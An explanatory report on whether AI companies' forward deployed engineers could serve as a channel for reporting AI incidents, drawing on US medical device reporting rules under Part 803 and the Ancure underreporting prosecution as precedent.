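# Field deployment staff as a channel for reporting AI incidents, with medical devices as the precedent

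## Field staff in medical devices and in AI

Makers of medical devices in the United States must file a medical device report with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when one of their products may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. These deaths, injuries and malfunctions are called adverse events, even if no one has proved that the product was the cause.

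A medical device maker learns a great deal through its field staff, the people who work at or with its customers. Many of them spend most of the week inside hospitals. US law considers a manufacturer aware of a reportable event as soon as any of its employees is, and the reporting deadline runs from then.

AI companies have begun to place staff inside their customers' organisations in a similar way. These staff, called forward deployed engineers or deployment engineers, build and run AI systems there. New laws require some AI developers, the companies that make the models or systems, to report certain serious incidents. But many failures happen at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and the developer may never hear of them. A deployment engineer, who despite the similar name normally works on the vendor's side and not for the deployer, might. The device industry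 has about forty years of experience relevant to whether a reporting duty like the device makers', based on what these engineers know, would reveal safety failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

### What device field staff do

A sales representative for a maker of artificial joints or spinal implants brings trays of instruments and a range of implant sizes to the hospital, stands in the operating theatre during the procedure, and tells the surgeon and nurses which parts fit together and in what order. A surgeon may use a given system a few times a month, while the representative may see it used several times a week.

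Clinical specialists, many of them former nurses or technologists, are more directly involved in care. When a cardiologist implants a pacemaker, the manufacturer's specialist often operates the programmer, a dedicated computer that tests the wires running to the heart and adjusts the pacing. The specialist may return for check-ups, when the programmer shows the battery's condition and any faults the device has stored.

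Service technicians work mainly with equipment. They install and repair scanners, ventilators, infusion pumps and laboratory analysers, and they also replace worn parts and download error logs. After each visit they write a service record of what they found and did.

Field representatives are well placed to learn of device problems before the manufacturer's head office does. They are often in the room when a device fails. When they aren't, a nurse whose pump has stopped will probably call the representative, whose number is on the wall, before writing to a complaints department. Representatives also see more than one hospital. If three surgeons in three cities each blame a jammed instrument on their own handling, a representative who stood beside all three is better placed to suspect the instrument.

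Technicians find faults that nobody has complained about. Under device regulations, a complaint is any communication alleging a fault in a marketed device, and the company has to record it and assess whether it is reportable. A technician who finds a cracked housing during routine maintenance has received no complaint. The crack may be a near miss, a failure that could have caused harm but did not, and it may be documented only in the service record.

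Field staff still miss some failures. When an implant fails after five years, the patient goes to a doctor's office where no company representative is present. Patients use many devices at home, and hospitals' own biomedical engineers repair equipment without calling the manufacturer.

### The deployment engineer's job

The job predates the present generation of AI. AI Engineer's *Forward-deployed engineering*, a guide based largely on talks at the AI Engineer conferences, traces the title to the data-analysis company Palantir, which was using it by about 2012. Much of Palantir's software ran on customers' premises, so the engineer who sat with the users could also investigate on site when an installation went down. At Airbus, a Palantir team brought work orders, missing-parts records and quality issues into one interface for manufacturing staff. Palantir's product engineers looked for tasks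 that recurred across customers and built shared tools for them. Field engineers thus had a channel to the people who maintained the product, and AI companies have kept this arrangement.

An AI deployment engineer first helps the customer choose what the AI should do. According to OpenAI (2026), a typical engagement starts with a diagnostic of where AI could create the most value, and the engineers then pick a few workflows with the customer's leadership and operating teams. They work inside the organisation to design, build, test and deploy a production system, meaning one that staff rely on in daily work. Most of the work is connecting OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools, controls and business processes.

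Hospitals and clinics are among the intended customers. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a network of physician practices whose clinicians spend hours a day on documentation, medical coding, compliance reviews and prior authorisations (the approvals insurers require before paying for a treatment). Engineers would sit down with clinicians and IT staff and build tools to fit how they already work. This would put AI field staff in much the same buildings as the device representatives.

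OpenAI's teams usually have one to five engineers and work with a customer for months to years, according to 赵颖 (Zhao Ying) in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. One engineer helped the Spanish bank BBVA with a tool for analysing credit risk that the bank's own staff had worked on for months. The engineer proposed a different design, in which some AI agents check the output of others, and accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. Through such work, an engineer learns how often and in what way the system is wrong on the customer's own cases, which a lab's general benchmarks cannot show.

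After launch, the engineers troubleshoot, though how long they continue varies. Anthropic promises that its services firm will support customers over the long term, whereas *Why forward-deployed engineers should build capability, not dependency* (2026), from the Canadian model developer Cohere, presents the customer's independence as the goal. Cohere's engineers help customers build test suites so that they can check for themselves that a system still behaves after a change of model or configuration. AI Engineer likewise recommends a rehearsed handover in which the customer's staff find a failed case, restrict the service and recover it while the original engineer only watches. A device representative keeps returning as long as the hospital buys implants, but a deployment engineer who has done the job well may leave, and after that hears only about the problems the customer chooses to pass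 on.

### Growth in 2026, and who employs the engineers

*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers as AI focus shifts* (Liang, 2026) reported in June that AI companies had spent much of the year racing to hire for the role. The two largest moves came within a week of each other in May.

OpenAI already had an in-house team of more than 100 such engineers, according to Zhao. On 11 May it launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, a separate business with more than $4 billion of initial investment and 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators as partners. OpenAI owns a majority of the company and controls it. On the same day it agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm, which would bring about 150 deployment engineers and specialists. A second purchase, of Northslope, followed, and Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* put the combined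 workforce at "hundreds" of engineers. Zhao writes that some of OpenAI's in-house staff were also to join on secondment, while the new company was still selecting its first customers. In August, IBM agreed to place OpenAI-trained deployment engineers within its consulting services, Greiner (2026) reported in *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services*.

Anthropic instead joined the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs in announcing a new services firm for mid-sized companies on 4 May. Goldman Sachs (2026) called it "a standalone entity". *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put the committed capital at about $1.5 billion. The firm bought the engineering company Fractional AI in May and took the name Ode with Anthropic on 15 July. Fractional AI's team and engineers from Anthropic form its operational core,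 according to Hellman & Friedman (2026).

Ode then grew quickly, from 100 engineers in July, according to MarketScale, to roughly 160 in late August, according to *AI: Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* (Parekh, 2026). *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* (Millward, 2026) reports that Ode also bought another services firm in August. In November, The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* described AI labs and private equity firms as still working out how to hire enough engineers for their joint ventures, and how to charge for them.

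By December 2026, then, people doing nearly identical work had four kinds of employer.

| Employer | Examples | Tie to the lab that makes the model |
|---|---|---|
| The lab itself | OpenAI's in-house team; Anthropic's Applied AI staff | The engineer is the lab's own employee |
| A majority-owned company | OpenAI Deployment Company | OpenAI owns most of it and controls it |
| A standalone firm | Ode | Anthropic is a founding partner and supplies some of the engineers |
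| A consultancy | IBM for OpenAI; Accenture, Deloitte and PwC for Anthropic | Partnership agreement |

Under the device rule, a manufacturer is considered to know what its employees know. A similar rule that named only the AI lab would clearly cover the first row of the table. Whether it covered the other rows would depend largely on how the law treated affiliates and contractors. Parekh reports that Ode's three lead partners each committed around $300 million, which would make Anthropic's contribution about a fifth of the total. Ode is a difficult case because its employees are not Anthropic's but work alongside Anthropic's engineers. An Anthropic engineer and an Ode employee could therefore see the same failure, and only the engineer's knowledge would count as Anthropic's.

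Ode uses Anthropic's models where it can and rivals' models where it cannot, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*. An Ode engineer may therefore be the first to see a fault in a model from a company that Ode deals with only as a customer.

### What an engineer on site can see

An AI lab sees, at most, its model's inputs and outputs, and some business customers do not let it keep even those. It does not see what the customer's software did with an output, whether staff checked it, or what happened to the patient or loan applicant.

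AI Engineer's guide discusses a fault of this kind. An automated system updates the wrong case in a queue, and the receiving software confirms that the update succeeded. The right case goes on waiting, and nothing in the exchange looks abnormal from outside. To find the error, someone has to compare the case that changed with the one that should have changed, which takes access to the customer's records and some understanding of the work.

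Cohere describes a customer whose agent kept failing at its task of preparing briefings before meetings from calendars and other sources. Cohere's engineer found that the agent's instructions referred to tools that did not exist, and that some of the real tools could not handle the amount of material the task required. The engineer rebuilt the agent and modified the tools. Cohere argues that an outside consultant would have had less chance of finding such causes, since a vendor's engineer can inspect the underlying code and talk directly to the people who wrote it. Cohere sells the service it is praising, but the argument is credible, and it also applies to incident reporting. An IBM consultant and an OpenAI employee may see the same bad output, but the OpenAI employee has a better chance of learning whether the fault lies in the model, where it could affect every other customer, or in one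 customer's setup.

Some of this knowledge already reaches the lab. AI Engineer's write-up of a talk by two Anthropic employees says that one of them, Alexander Bricken of the Applied AI team, carries findings from customers into product and model research. The purpose of this channel, though, is to improve the product.

Coverage is the obvious weakness. OpenAI says that more than one million businesses have adopted its products. If it had 500 deployment engineers and sent each to a different customer, they would be present at no more than one business in 2,000. They could surely observe a larger share of the serious risk, because OpenAI sends them to complex organisations and demanding settings, but nobody has measured that share. They also don't observe members of the public using chatbots at home. Device makers have better coverage, since a representative attends most operations for some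 implants.

### Six steps from an observation to a regulator

Even when field staff are present, six steps separate a failure from any action by a regulator, and a report can be lost at each one. Two hypothetical cases illustrate these steps. In the first, a hospital infusion pump runs too fast, and a nurse stops it before the patient is harmed. In the second, an AI system that drafts prior authorisations for a network of physician practices attaches one patient's test results to another patient's request, and the insurer refuses the treatment.

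1. Someone on the field staff sees the failure, or hears of it. The nurse mentions the pump to a visiting technician. A deployment engineer, going through the week's refusals, notices that a name and a test result do not match.
2. That person recognises it as a safety matter. The technician could equally well write "replaced module, tested OK", and the engineer could log a lookup bug and fix it before lunch. Both entries would be true, and neither would alert anyone.
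3. The person escalates it, which means passing the observation to the people in the company who decide whether it must be reported. At a device maker this is usually a complaint-handling or regulatory unit. An AI vendor may or may not have an equivalent.
4. The company judges whether the event is reportable. For the pump, where nobody came to harm, the test is whether the malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. For the authorisation system, the answer depends on the statute. An AI incident, broadly, is an event in which the use or behaviour of an AI system causes harm, but each law defines its own narrower class of incidents that companies must report, and a delayed treatment at one clinic might well fall outside it.
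5. The company files the report. The FDA stores medical device reports in a public database called MAUDE. If a reportable event never gets there, that is underreporting, which is a separate problem from lateness.
6. The regulator acts on it, by asking the company for more information, inspecting a plant, warning hospitals or pressing for a recall. For this someone has to read the report and, often, connect it with others like it.

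The second step is probably harder in AI than in devices. A pump that runs too fast has departed from its specification, but an AI system is usually expected to make some errors. BBVA's tool, for example, is 80% accurate by the bank's own measure, and everyone involved regards it as a success. An engineer who works with such a system every day has to decide which of its many errors are safety matters, without a specification to settle the question.

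The third step may fail because engineers may have no set route for reporting to a legal or safety team. AI Engineer's guide proposes a scheme for routing what engineers find in the field. Support and engineering handle features that fail, those who provide guidance and training handle features that people struggle to use, and the product group handles missing capabilities. Each group returns a decision to the field team. The scheme includes no route to a legal or safety team. This is one guide's proposal, and individual companies may well have such a route, but the scheme follows the usual software practice of fixing a fault and telling the customer. The engineer with the mismatched test results could follow it exactly, and nobody outside the clinic would know of the refused treatment except the people who fixed the bug.

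Because the steps happen in sequence, the losses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first five steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. Then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of reportable failures reach the regulator. Making escalation alone perfect raises this to 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A legal duty on engineers to escalate would gain more than that if the accompanying training also helped them recognise the failures they see. It would gain less where the first step often fails because no engineer is present to see the failure.

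## The US rule: what any employee knows, the manufacturer knows

Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires companies and hospitals, not individuals, to send medical device reports. If a technician hears of a failing pump, the technician's employer must report it to the FDA, and the deadline runs from the day the technician heard.

### Origins of the rule

Congress provided for device reporting in 1976, and the FDA issued its first reporting rule, for manufacturers and importers, in September 1984. FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Reporting* (2005), a plain-language rewrite of the rule, recounts the later changes. To get more complete reports, Congress extended the duty to hospitals and distributors in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. The FDA revised the rule in December 1995, and its explanation of that revision is still the source of much of the detail on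 malfunctions. In 1997 Congress ended distributors' duty to report but still required them to keep records.

### What a manufacturer has to report

A manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The current rule, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), covers information "from any source" that reasonably suggests one of these has occurred. FDA's guidance on the rule, *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), lists telephone calls, emails, scientific articles, legal documents and reports from sales and service representatives among the possible sources. A nurse's spoken remark to a representative can therefore be enough to require a report.

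The standard of evidence is low. The information only has to "reasonably suggest" a reportable event, and a death or serious injury is reportable if the device *may* have caused or contributed to it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), observations and opinions can meet this standard, as can established facts. Filing a report is not in itself an admission of fault by the company.

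A company does not have to report an event if it has information that would lead a person qualified to make a medical judgment to reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute to the harm. Physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers count as qualified. A sales representative's opinion that the surgeon was to blame would probably not be enough. If the company doesn't report, it must keep the information on file, where an FDA inspector can check it.

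The company might have to report even if the surgeon was to blame, because a device can contribute to harm through user error. *Post Marketing Issues*, Mullen's course slides on device law, gives the example of an insulin pump. A hospital told the manufacturer that its pump had been a factor in a patient's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood caused by too little insulin, but attributed the event to user error. Mullen, quoting what appears to be an inspection finding, says the company should have reported it. The FDA wants such reports because users' mistakes often reflect problems with a device's labelling, controls or design. If user error was the only cause and nobody died or was seriously injured, the company only has to keep a record.

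An injury is serious if it is life-threatening, if it permanently impairs a body function or permanently damages a body structure, or if it needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent such harm. An injury can meet this definition even if the device worked as designed.

A company must report a malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to do serious harm. A malfunction is any failure to meet the device's performance specifications, including every claim in its labelling, or otherwise to perform as intended. The company cannot argue that a recurrence is improbable, because the FDA presumes that a malfunction that has happened once will happen again. "Likely" means less here than in ordinary speech, since the 1995 explanation, which the guidance repeats, requires only that the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence be "not remote". Once a malfunction has contributed to one death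 or serious injury, the FDA presumes it is likely to do so again, and the company must report further cases even if they are harmless.

Under the FDA's guidance, a malfunction is reportable if its recurrence would be likely to cause serious harm, even if a technician can correct it during routine service. In the earlier example of the infusion pump that ran too fast, the malfunction still had to be reported after the technician wrote "replaced module, tested OK".

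Since 2018, according to Mullen, the FDA has let manufacturers of certain lower-risk products report some malfunctions in quarterly summaries. Deaths and serious injuries still need individual reports.

### The 30-day and 5-day clocks

A manufacturer normally has 30 calendar days to report an event, counted from the day after any of its employees becomes aware of it. The Code of Federal Regulations defines becoming aware as acquiring information that reasonably suggests a reportable event has occurred. On that wording, the employee does not have to understand the information's significance. A technician who hears that a pump ran fast and sees no problem has probably still started the 30 days.

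This rule gives manufacturers a strong reason to train people outside the regulatory department. The FDA believes manufacturers have a responsibility to tell all employees, including those in sales, installation and service, to pass on adverse event information immediately. This guidance is not binding, but Part 803 requires written procedures for identifying and evaluating possible events in time.

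Under the eCFR's section on 5-day reports, a manufacturer has five work days to report once it becomes aware that a reportable event calls for remedial action, because the public would otherwise face an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Remedial action means any action, beyond routine maintenance or servicing, needed to stop the event from happening again. Replacing a part in every pump of a model would count, but repairing only the pump that failed does not.

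The 5-day clock starts only with the knowledge of employees who manage or supervise people with regulatory, scientific or technical responsibilities, or whose own duties relate to collecting and reporting adverse events. The FDA does not expect non-technical staff to recognise that an event calls for remedial action. This seems reasonable, because any employee can learn that a pump ran fast, but seeing that the whole model needs a new part usually requires comparing many reports. A technician who suspects a pattern would not ordinarily start the clock, but the technician's supervisor, who manages technical staff, probably would.

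The one exception is when the FDA asks a manufacturer in writing for 5-day reports on a particular kind of event. Any employee's knowledge then starts the 5-day clock too.

Federal law prohibits failing to file a required report. The FDA can respond with seizures, injunctions and civil penalties, and companies can also face criminal prosecution, as the maker of the Ancure device did.

### What the company has to find out

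A technician will rarely remember enough of a conversation to complete a report, so manufacturers have to ask questions. They must supply all information "reasonably known" to them. According to the eCFR, this covers what they already have, what they could learn by contacting the hospital or whoever else reported the event, and what they could learn by testing the device. They must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause.

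The FDA expects the company to make a good-faith effort to get information about an event. How much effort it expects depends largely on the nature and severity of the event, but the company should make at least one written request and keep a record of each attempt and the response. After a malfunction, the company should find out whether a patient was involved and, if so, what happened to them.

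Missing details do not extend the deadline. The company files what it has and explains what is missing, then sends a supplementary report within 30 calendar days of receiving any new information that the original report would have had to include. Field staff can make these details much easier to collect. A technician can ask the nurse about the patient the same afternoon, whereas a complaint unit that writes a month later may find that the nurse has forgotten and the hospital has thrown the part away.

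### Hospitals and importers

Part 803 also applies to hospitals, nursing homes, surgical centres and outpatient clinics, which it calls device user facilities, but not to doctors' offices. Device user facilities and importers have narrower duties than manufacturers. The eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* sets out the importers' duties.

| Who | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions | Deadline |
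|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA, if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days in urgent cases |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, on the same test | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital or other user facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty to report | 10 work days |
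| Distributor | Keeps records only | Keeps records only | Keeps records only | None |

The most important gap for field staff is that a hospital need not tell anyone about a near miss, such as a nurse stopping a runaway pump before it does any harm. The manufacturer will learn of it only if someone chooses to mention it, and a visiting technician or representative is often the easiest person to tell. A doctor's office that discovers a failed implant also has no duty under Part 803 to report even a serious injury.

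A hospital's awareness is also harder to establish than a manufacturer's. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a hospital is aware of an event only when its medical personnel are. This term covers licensed carers, people with professional or scientific qualifications, staff who receive medical complaints or adverse event reports, and the supervisors of all these. A receptionist who learns of an event can therefore start the reporting period for a manufacturer, but would not normally do so for a hospital.

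### Service records

A separate regulation on quality management, Part 820, governs how manufacturers handle complaints and repairs. A complaint is an allegation made by somebody, but a technician may find a dangerous fault that nobody has alleged. Until 2 February 2026, section 820.200(c) of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Servicing*, covered this case. A manufacturer that received a service report of an event reportable under Part 803 automatically had to consider it a complaint, and to evaluate and investigate it as it would a complaint from a hospital.

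FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) directed inspectors to look for reportable events in service records as well as complaint files, and to determine whether the company had an adequate system for screening repair and service requests. It also noted that not every service report is a complaint. Most service visits are for worn parts and routine checks.

In *Complaint Files*, a training presentation on the old rule, the FDA's Liu describes two ways to do the screening. A company can train its technicians to spot possible complaints and send them to the complaint unit, or the unit can review every service record. Training costs less but depends on the technician recognising a safety matter, the second of the six steps between a failure and action by a regulator. If the unit reviews every record, people who know the reporting rules make the decision, but they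 see only what the technician wrote down.

The old provision could not solve that problem because it applied to a service report that *represented* a reportable event, and somebody first had to recognize that it did. The required contents of a service report did not help much. It had to include the device's name and identifying numbers, the date, the technician's name, the service performed and any test data. The technician did not have to record what had gone wrong or whether the device had been connected to a patient. A complaint record, by contrast, had to include the nature and details of the complaint.

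The replacement regulation took effect on 2 February 2026. It incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management at device companies, and adds some FDA requirements. One of these, the eCFR's *Control of records*, keeps nearly the same list for service records but omits the sentence that made a reportable service record a complaint automatically. Under clause 7.5.4 of ISO 13485, manufacturers must still analyse their service records, but they now decide case by case whether to handle the information as a complaint.

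The practical difference is probably small. In *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), the FDA called the old and new requirements substantially similar and said it did not expect many differences in interpretation. It said it added the record-keeping requirements so that complaint and service records would capture the information Part 803 calls for. A company also cannot avoid a report by filing the event as a repair, since the 30 days run from when the technician learns of the event in either case. The FDA did give inspectors more access by ending an exemption that had let companies withhold internal audits and management reviews. If an internal audit finds that service records are not reaching the complaint unit, an inspector can now ask to see that audit.

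### Independent agents and distributors

Many manufacturers sell through independent agents, who may stand in the operating theatre just as an employed representative would. Part 803 of the Code of Federal Regulations does not mention these agents. It attributes to a manufacturer the knowledge of "any of your employees", and an independent agent is not an employee. The equivalent definition for hospitals is broader, covering medical personnel who are employed by the facility "or otherwise formally affiliated" with it. The drafters did not use similar wording for manufacturers.

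Under the rule's plain wording, then, a manufacturer is not considered to know something just because an agent does. The manufacturer's reporting period starts when the agent tells an employee, or when the information reaches the company in some other way. A court or the FDA might take a stricter view if the company had trained and directed the agent like its own staff. The FDA's guidance mentions contractors and consultants who review and process complaints for a manufacturer, and recommends that the company's procedures set out their roles, but these are office roles more than sales roles.

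Some agents may count as distributors, since the definition includes anyone other than the manufacturer or importer who "furthers the marketing" of a device on its way to the final seller. This would add little, because Part 803 requires distributors to keep records but not to send them to the FDA or the manufacturer. Under the eCFR's *What are the requirements for establishing and maintaining MDR files or records*, distributors must record all allegations of a deficiency, including spoken ones, and keep the records for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. FDA employees may inspect and copy these records, but until someone does, an observation can remain in the distributor's files. Between 1992 and the 1997 change in the law, the distributor would have had to report a death or serious injury to both the FDA and the manufacturer.

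### The European rule

The European Union's device regulation, as adopted in 2017, sets shorter deadlines, which depend on severity. Manufacturers have 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. Serious incidents include those that might have led to such harm, so near misses can qualify, as they can in the United States.

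The starting point is similar too. EU guidance counts from the day the first employee or representative of the manufacturer's organisation receives information about the potential incident. "Representative" could include an independent agent whom the American definition leaves out.

### A report due on day 30

Suppose on Monday 2 March 2026 a nurse tells a manufacturer's visiting technician that an infusion pump ran too fast and that she stopped it in time. The technician replaces a module and files a service record. The company's complaint unit reviews service records once a month and gets to this one on Friday 27 March.

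| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday 2 March | The technician hears of the failure, and the company becomes aware |
| 25 | Friday 27 March | The complaint unit reads the service record |
| 30 | Wednesday 1 April | The report is due at the FDA |

The complaint unit has five days left, including a weekend. By Wednesday it must write to the hospital, find out whether the patient was harmed, decide whether a recurrence would be likely to cause serious injury, and file the report electronically. If the hospital has not answered, the company must still file and explain what is missing. If the unit mistakenly counted from the day it read the record, it would think the deadline was 26 April and could file 25 days late.

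If the technician's supervisor had realised on Tuesday 3 March that every pump of that model needed a new module to prevent substantial harm to the public, the company would have had five work days to report, until 10 March. If the head of the complaint unit had been the first to realise this, on 27 March, the 5-day limit would have fallen on 3 April, but the ordinary deadline of 1 April would still have applied.

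If the pump had seriously injured the patient, the hospital would have had to notify the manufacturer within ten work days, by 16 March. The complaint unit might then have heard from the hospital before it read its own technician's service record. Because there was no injury, the hospital had no such duty, and the complaint unit had to rely on the service record.

If the nurse had spoken to an independent agent who told the company only on 27 March, the wording of Part 803 would have given the manufacturer until 26 April to report. If the nurse had told an employed technician and the EU's 15-day limit had applied, the report would have been due on 17 March, ten days before the complaint unit learned of the incident.

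## Ancure: a company representative at every operation

Endovascular Technologies, a device maker in Menlo Park, California, had a sales representative in the operating theatre when surgeons used its Ancure device. The company therefore learned of malfunctions on the day they happened, which started the usual 30-day period for reporting them. Between September 1999 and March 2001 it reported about 6% of the events it should have reported. In June 2003 it pleaded guilty to ten felonies.

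### The device and the terms of its approval

Ancure treated abdominal aortic aneurysms, weak stretches of the body's main artery that balloon and can burst. Surgeons generally repaired these by opening the abdomen. The Appellate Court of Illinois' *Allianz Insurance Company v. Guidant Corporation* (2008) describes the alternative, a Y-shaped synthetic graft on a delivery catheter. The surgeon made small cuts in the arteries of the groin, threaded the catheter up to the weak stretch and left the graft there to support the artery wall. The charges in the criminal case concerned only the delivery system, not how the graft performed once it was in place.

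Guidant, a much larger device company based in Indianapolis, had owned Endovascular Technologies since 1997. When the FDA approved Ancure in September 1999, it required a company representative to attend each operation as a condition of approval, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (2003), which prosecuted the case. The FDA treated this attendance as part of the product's training programme, and in February 2001, about a month before Ancure came off the market, it agreed to less than full attendance at some hospitals. The requirement was probably meant more to support surgeons who were new to the device than to collect reports of failures.

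### 172 reports out of 2,800

Endovascular Technologies sold 7,632 devices in the 19 months before it withdrew Ancure in March 2001. In that time it filed 172 medical device reports. In its plea it admitted that it should have filed another 2,628, so it had reported only 6.1% of 2,800 reportable events.

An FDA analyst who divided the reports received by the devices sold would have found a problem with about one device in 44. If each event involved a different device, the true figure was 37%, or more than one in three. (The press coverage summarised in California Healthline's *Guidant Subsidiary Pleads Guilty to 10 Felony Counts* put the failure rate at 34%, which leaves out the 172 events the company did report.)

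The unreported events included 12 deaths and 57 conversions, in which the surgeon had to abandon the catheter method and switch to emergency open surgery. Together these account for at most 69 of the 2,628 events, or less than 3%. The others were malfunctions and injuries that did not lead to a conversion. Guidant's chair of operations, A. Jay Graf, said that most of the events had not injured the patient.

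Most of the missing reports seem to have been about near misses, which hospitals do not have to report. The representative was the only person in the operating theatre whose employer was legally required to report these events to the FDA.

### Breaking the handle

In the most serious malfunction, the delivery system got stuck inside the patient. The surgeon could then open the abdomen, cut into the aorta, remove the broken device and repair the aneurysm by the older method, which Ancure was meant to make unnecessary.

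Some of the sales representatives worked out another way. The surgeon would break or cut the handle of the delivery system and pull out the catheters inside it one at a time. Nobody had tested this technique, and neither the surgeons nor the representatives who talked them through it during operations had been trained in it. The device's instructions did not explain it, and the company had not asked the FDA to approve it.

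According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, the representatives taught the technique to avoid conversions, because conversions were reportable. But under the FDA's test, the company had to report a stuck catheter even when the handle-breaking worked perfectly, because the catheter had malfunctioned and a patient might need emergency surgery if another one stuck.

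The technique did make the problem less noticeable to anyone outside the company. A conversion leaves the patient with a large abdominal wound, and the hospital would normally have to report a serious injury to the manufacturer. If breaking the handle works, the patient goes home as planned and the hospital has nothing it must report. The surgeon may remember a difficult case, but only the company could see that the same thing was happening in other hospitals.

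The representatives may well have believed that they were helping. A surgeon with a catheter stuck in a patient's aorta would have welcomed any way to avoid opening the abdomen, and a representative who knew of one would have found it hard to stay silent. This is partly why workarounds are a problem for any reporting system that relies on field staff. The person best able to fix a customer's problem is also the person who is supposed to report it, and once the problem is fixed, a report can easily seem unnecessary. A deployment engineer who patches a customer's AI system before anyone complains is in much the same position.

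Then a patient died in a case where the surgeon had used the technique. A group of employees concluded that the company had to tell the FDA about it. The company did not, and its representatives kept describing the technique to surgeons.

### The inspector's list

Head office knew about the failures in operating theatres. Staff repeatedly tabulated those that representatives reported and sent the results to company officials who had the authority to act on them.

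In July 2000 an FDA inspector visited the company's Menlo Park headquarters and asked for every complaint about one type of malfunction. The company handed over a list of 55, although it knew of hundreds.

The inspector had asked a good, specific question, which suggests the FDA already had some reason to worry about this malfunction, perhaps from the few reports the company had filed. But the answer depended on the company's search of its own files. The inspector might have found the discrepancy by asking for the internal tables, or by picking some operations at random and reading what the representatives had written about them. As it was, Ancure stayed on sale for another eight months.

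### The letter from seven employees

In October 2000, thirteen months after the approval, seven employees wrote anonymously to the FDA alleging fraud and a cover-up. According to the FDA's *Office of Criminal Investigation 2003*, the agency opened its investigation after receiving two anonymous letters and an inquiry from Senator Edward Kennedy's office. Prosecutors say the government first learned of the allegations from the seven employees' letter, and Mark Mershon of the FBI later credited the employees with much of the investigation's success.

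The company authorised an investigation, which found that some of the complaints were true and that the company was seriously violating both its own policies and the FDA's rules. Guidant had put new managers in charge of the subsidiary at the beginning of 2001, and in mid-March it halted production and sales. Its press release, as quoted by the Appellate Court of Illinois, attributed the decision to deficiencies in "regulatory processes and communications" with the FDA. Surgeons would not have learned from this explanation that the delivery system had failed in about a third of cases.

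On 23 March 2001 the company told the FDA that it had failed to file 2,623 reports, five fewer than the number in its later plea, and that it had improperly given doctors information about the handle-breaking technique. The company deserves some credit for this disclosure, which was almost complete and came more than two years before the conviction. But it came five months after the letter, and there is no way to know whether the company would have made it without the letter.

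Ancure went back on sale in August 2001 with new warnings and new instructions for doctors. That month the FDA also approved one design change and 20 manufacturing changes, all relating to the delivery catheter. The company could evidently change the catheter, and if the FDA had received 150 reports a month from the start, it would have had grounds to press for changes much earlier.

### The $92.4 million settlement

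Prosecutors filed the charges under seal on 9 June 2003, and three days later Endovascular Technologies pleaded guilty and was sentenced in San Francisco. According to CBS News' *Medical Firm Hid Surgery Flaws*, Judge Susan Illston asked a company vice president how it had happened, and he replied, "We did not do the right thing." The prosecutor told her that what happened was not the result of mistake or error.

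Nine of the ten counts were for shipping a misbranded device. The FDA explains that these charges stemmed from the company's intentional failure to report within 30 days. The tenth count, for making false statements to the government, concerned the list of 55 complaints.

The $92.4 million had three parts:

| Part | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $32.5 million |
| Criminal forfeiture | $10.9 million |
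| Civil settlement | $49 million |

The civil settlement was the largest part because public programmes had paid for many of the devices. The government claimed that the company had caused Medicare, Medicaid and the military veterans' health programme to spend millions of dollars on misbranded and adulterated products.

At the time, the settlement was the most that any defendant had paid for failing to report device malfunctions to the FDA. It came to about $35,000 per missing report. Guidant's aneurysm business had sales of about $63 million in 2002, according to BioWorld, so the settlement cost roughly a year and a half of that unit's revenue. It was less than 3% of Guidant's total annual sales of $3.2 billion.

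Guidant and its subsidiary, Endovascular Technologies, also signed a corporate integrity agreement, a set of compliance obligations that the US health department accepts in place of banning a company from public health programmes. AuntMinnie's *Guidant and OIG reach agreement* (2003) reported that the subsidiary was to concentrate on complaint handling and device reporting, the two functions that had failed. But four days after the plea, Guidant announced that it would discontinue Ancure, and the subsidiary was to cease operations. The strictest reforms applied to the subsidiary, so this let Guidant avoid the agreement's more onerous terms, according to The Gray Sheet's *Guidant Agrees With OIG To Educate Employees, Promote Reporting*.

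### The company's reply

Guidant's chief executive, Ronald Dollens, said that the subsidiary "had MDR information and intentionally failed to report it", and Graf said that Guidant had dismissed some of the managers responsible. But the company argued that patients had been at less risk than the number of missing reports implied.

Perfusion Newswire's *Aortic Abdominal Graft Production to End* reports a statement by Ralph Hall, the company's deputy general counsel, that only 5% of patients had suffered serious physical problems and that this rate was consistent with the clinical trials behind the FDA's approval. If Hall was right, the FDA had already accepted about this much harm when it approved the device, and the unreported events did not show the device to be more dangerous than the trials had.

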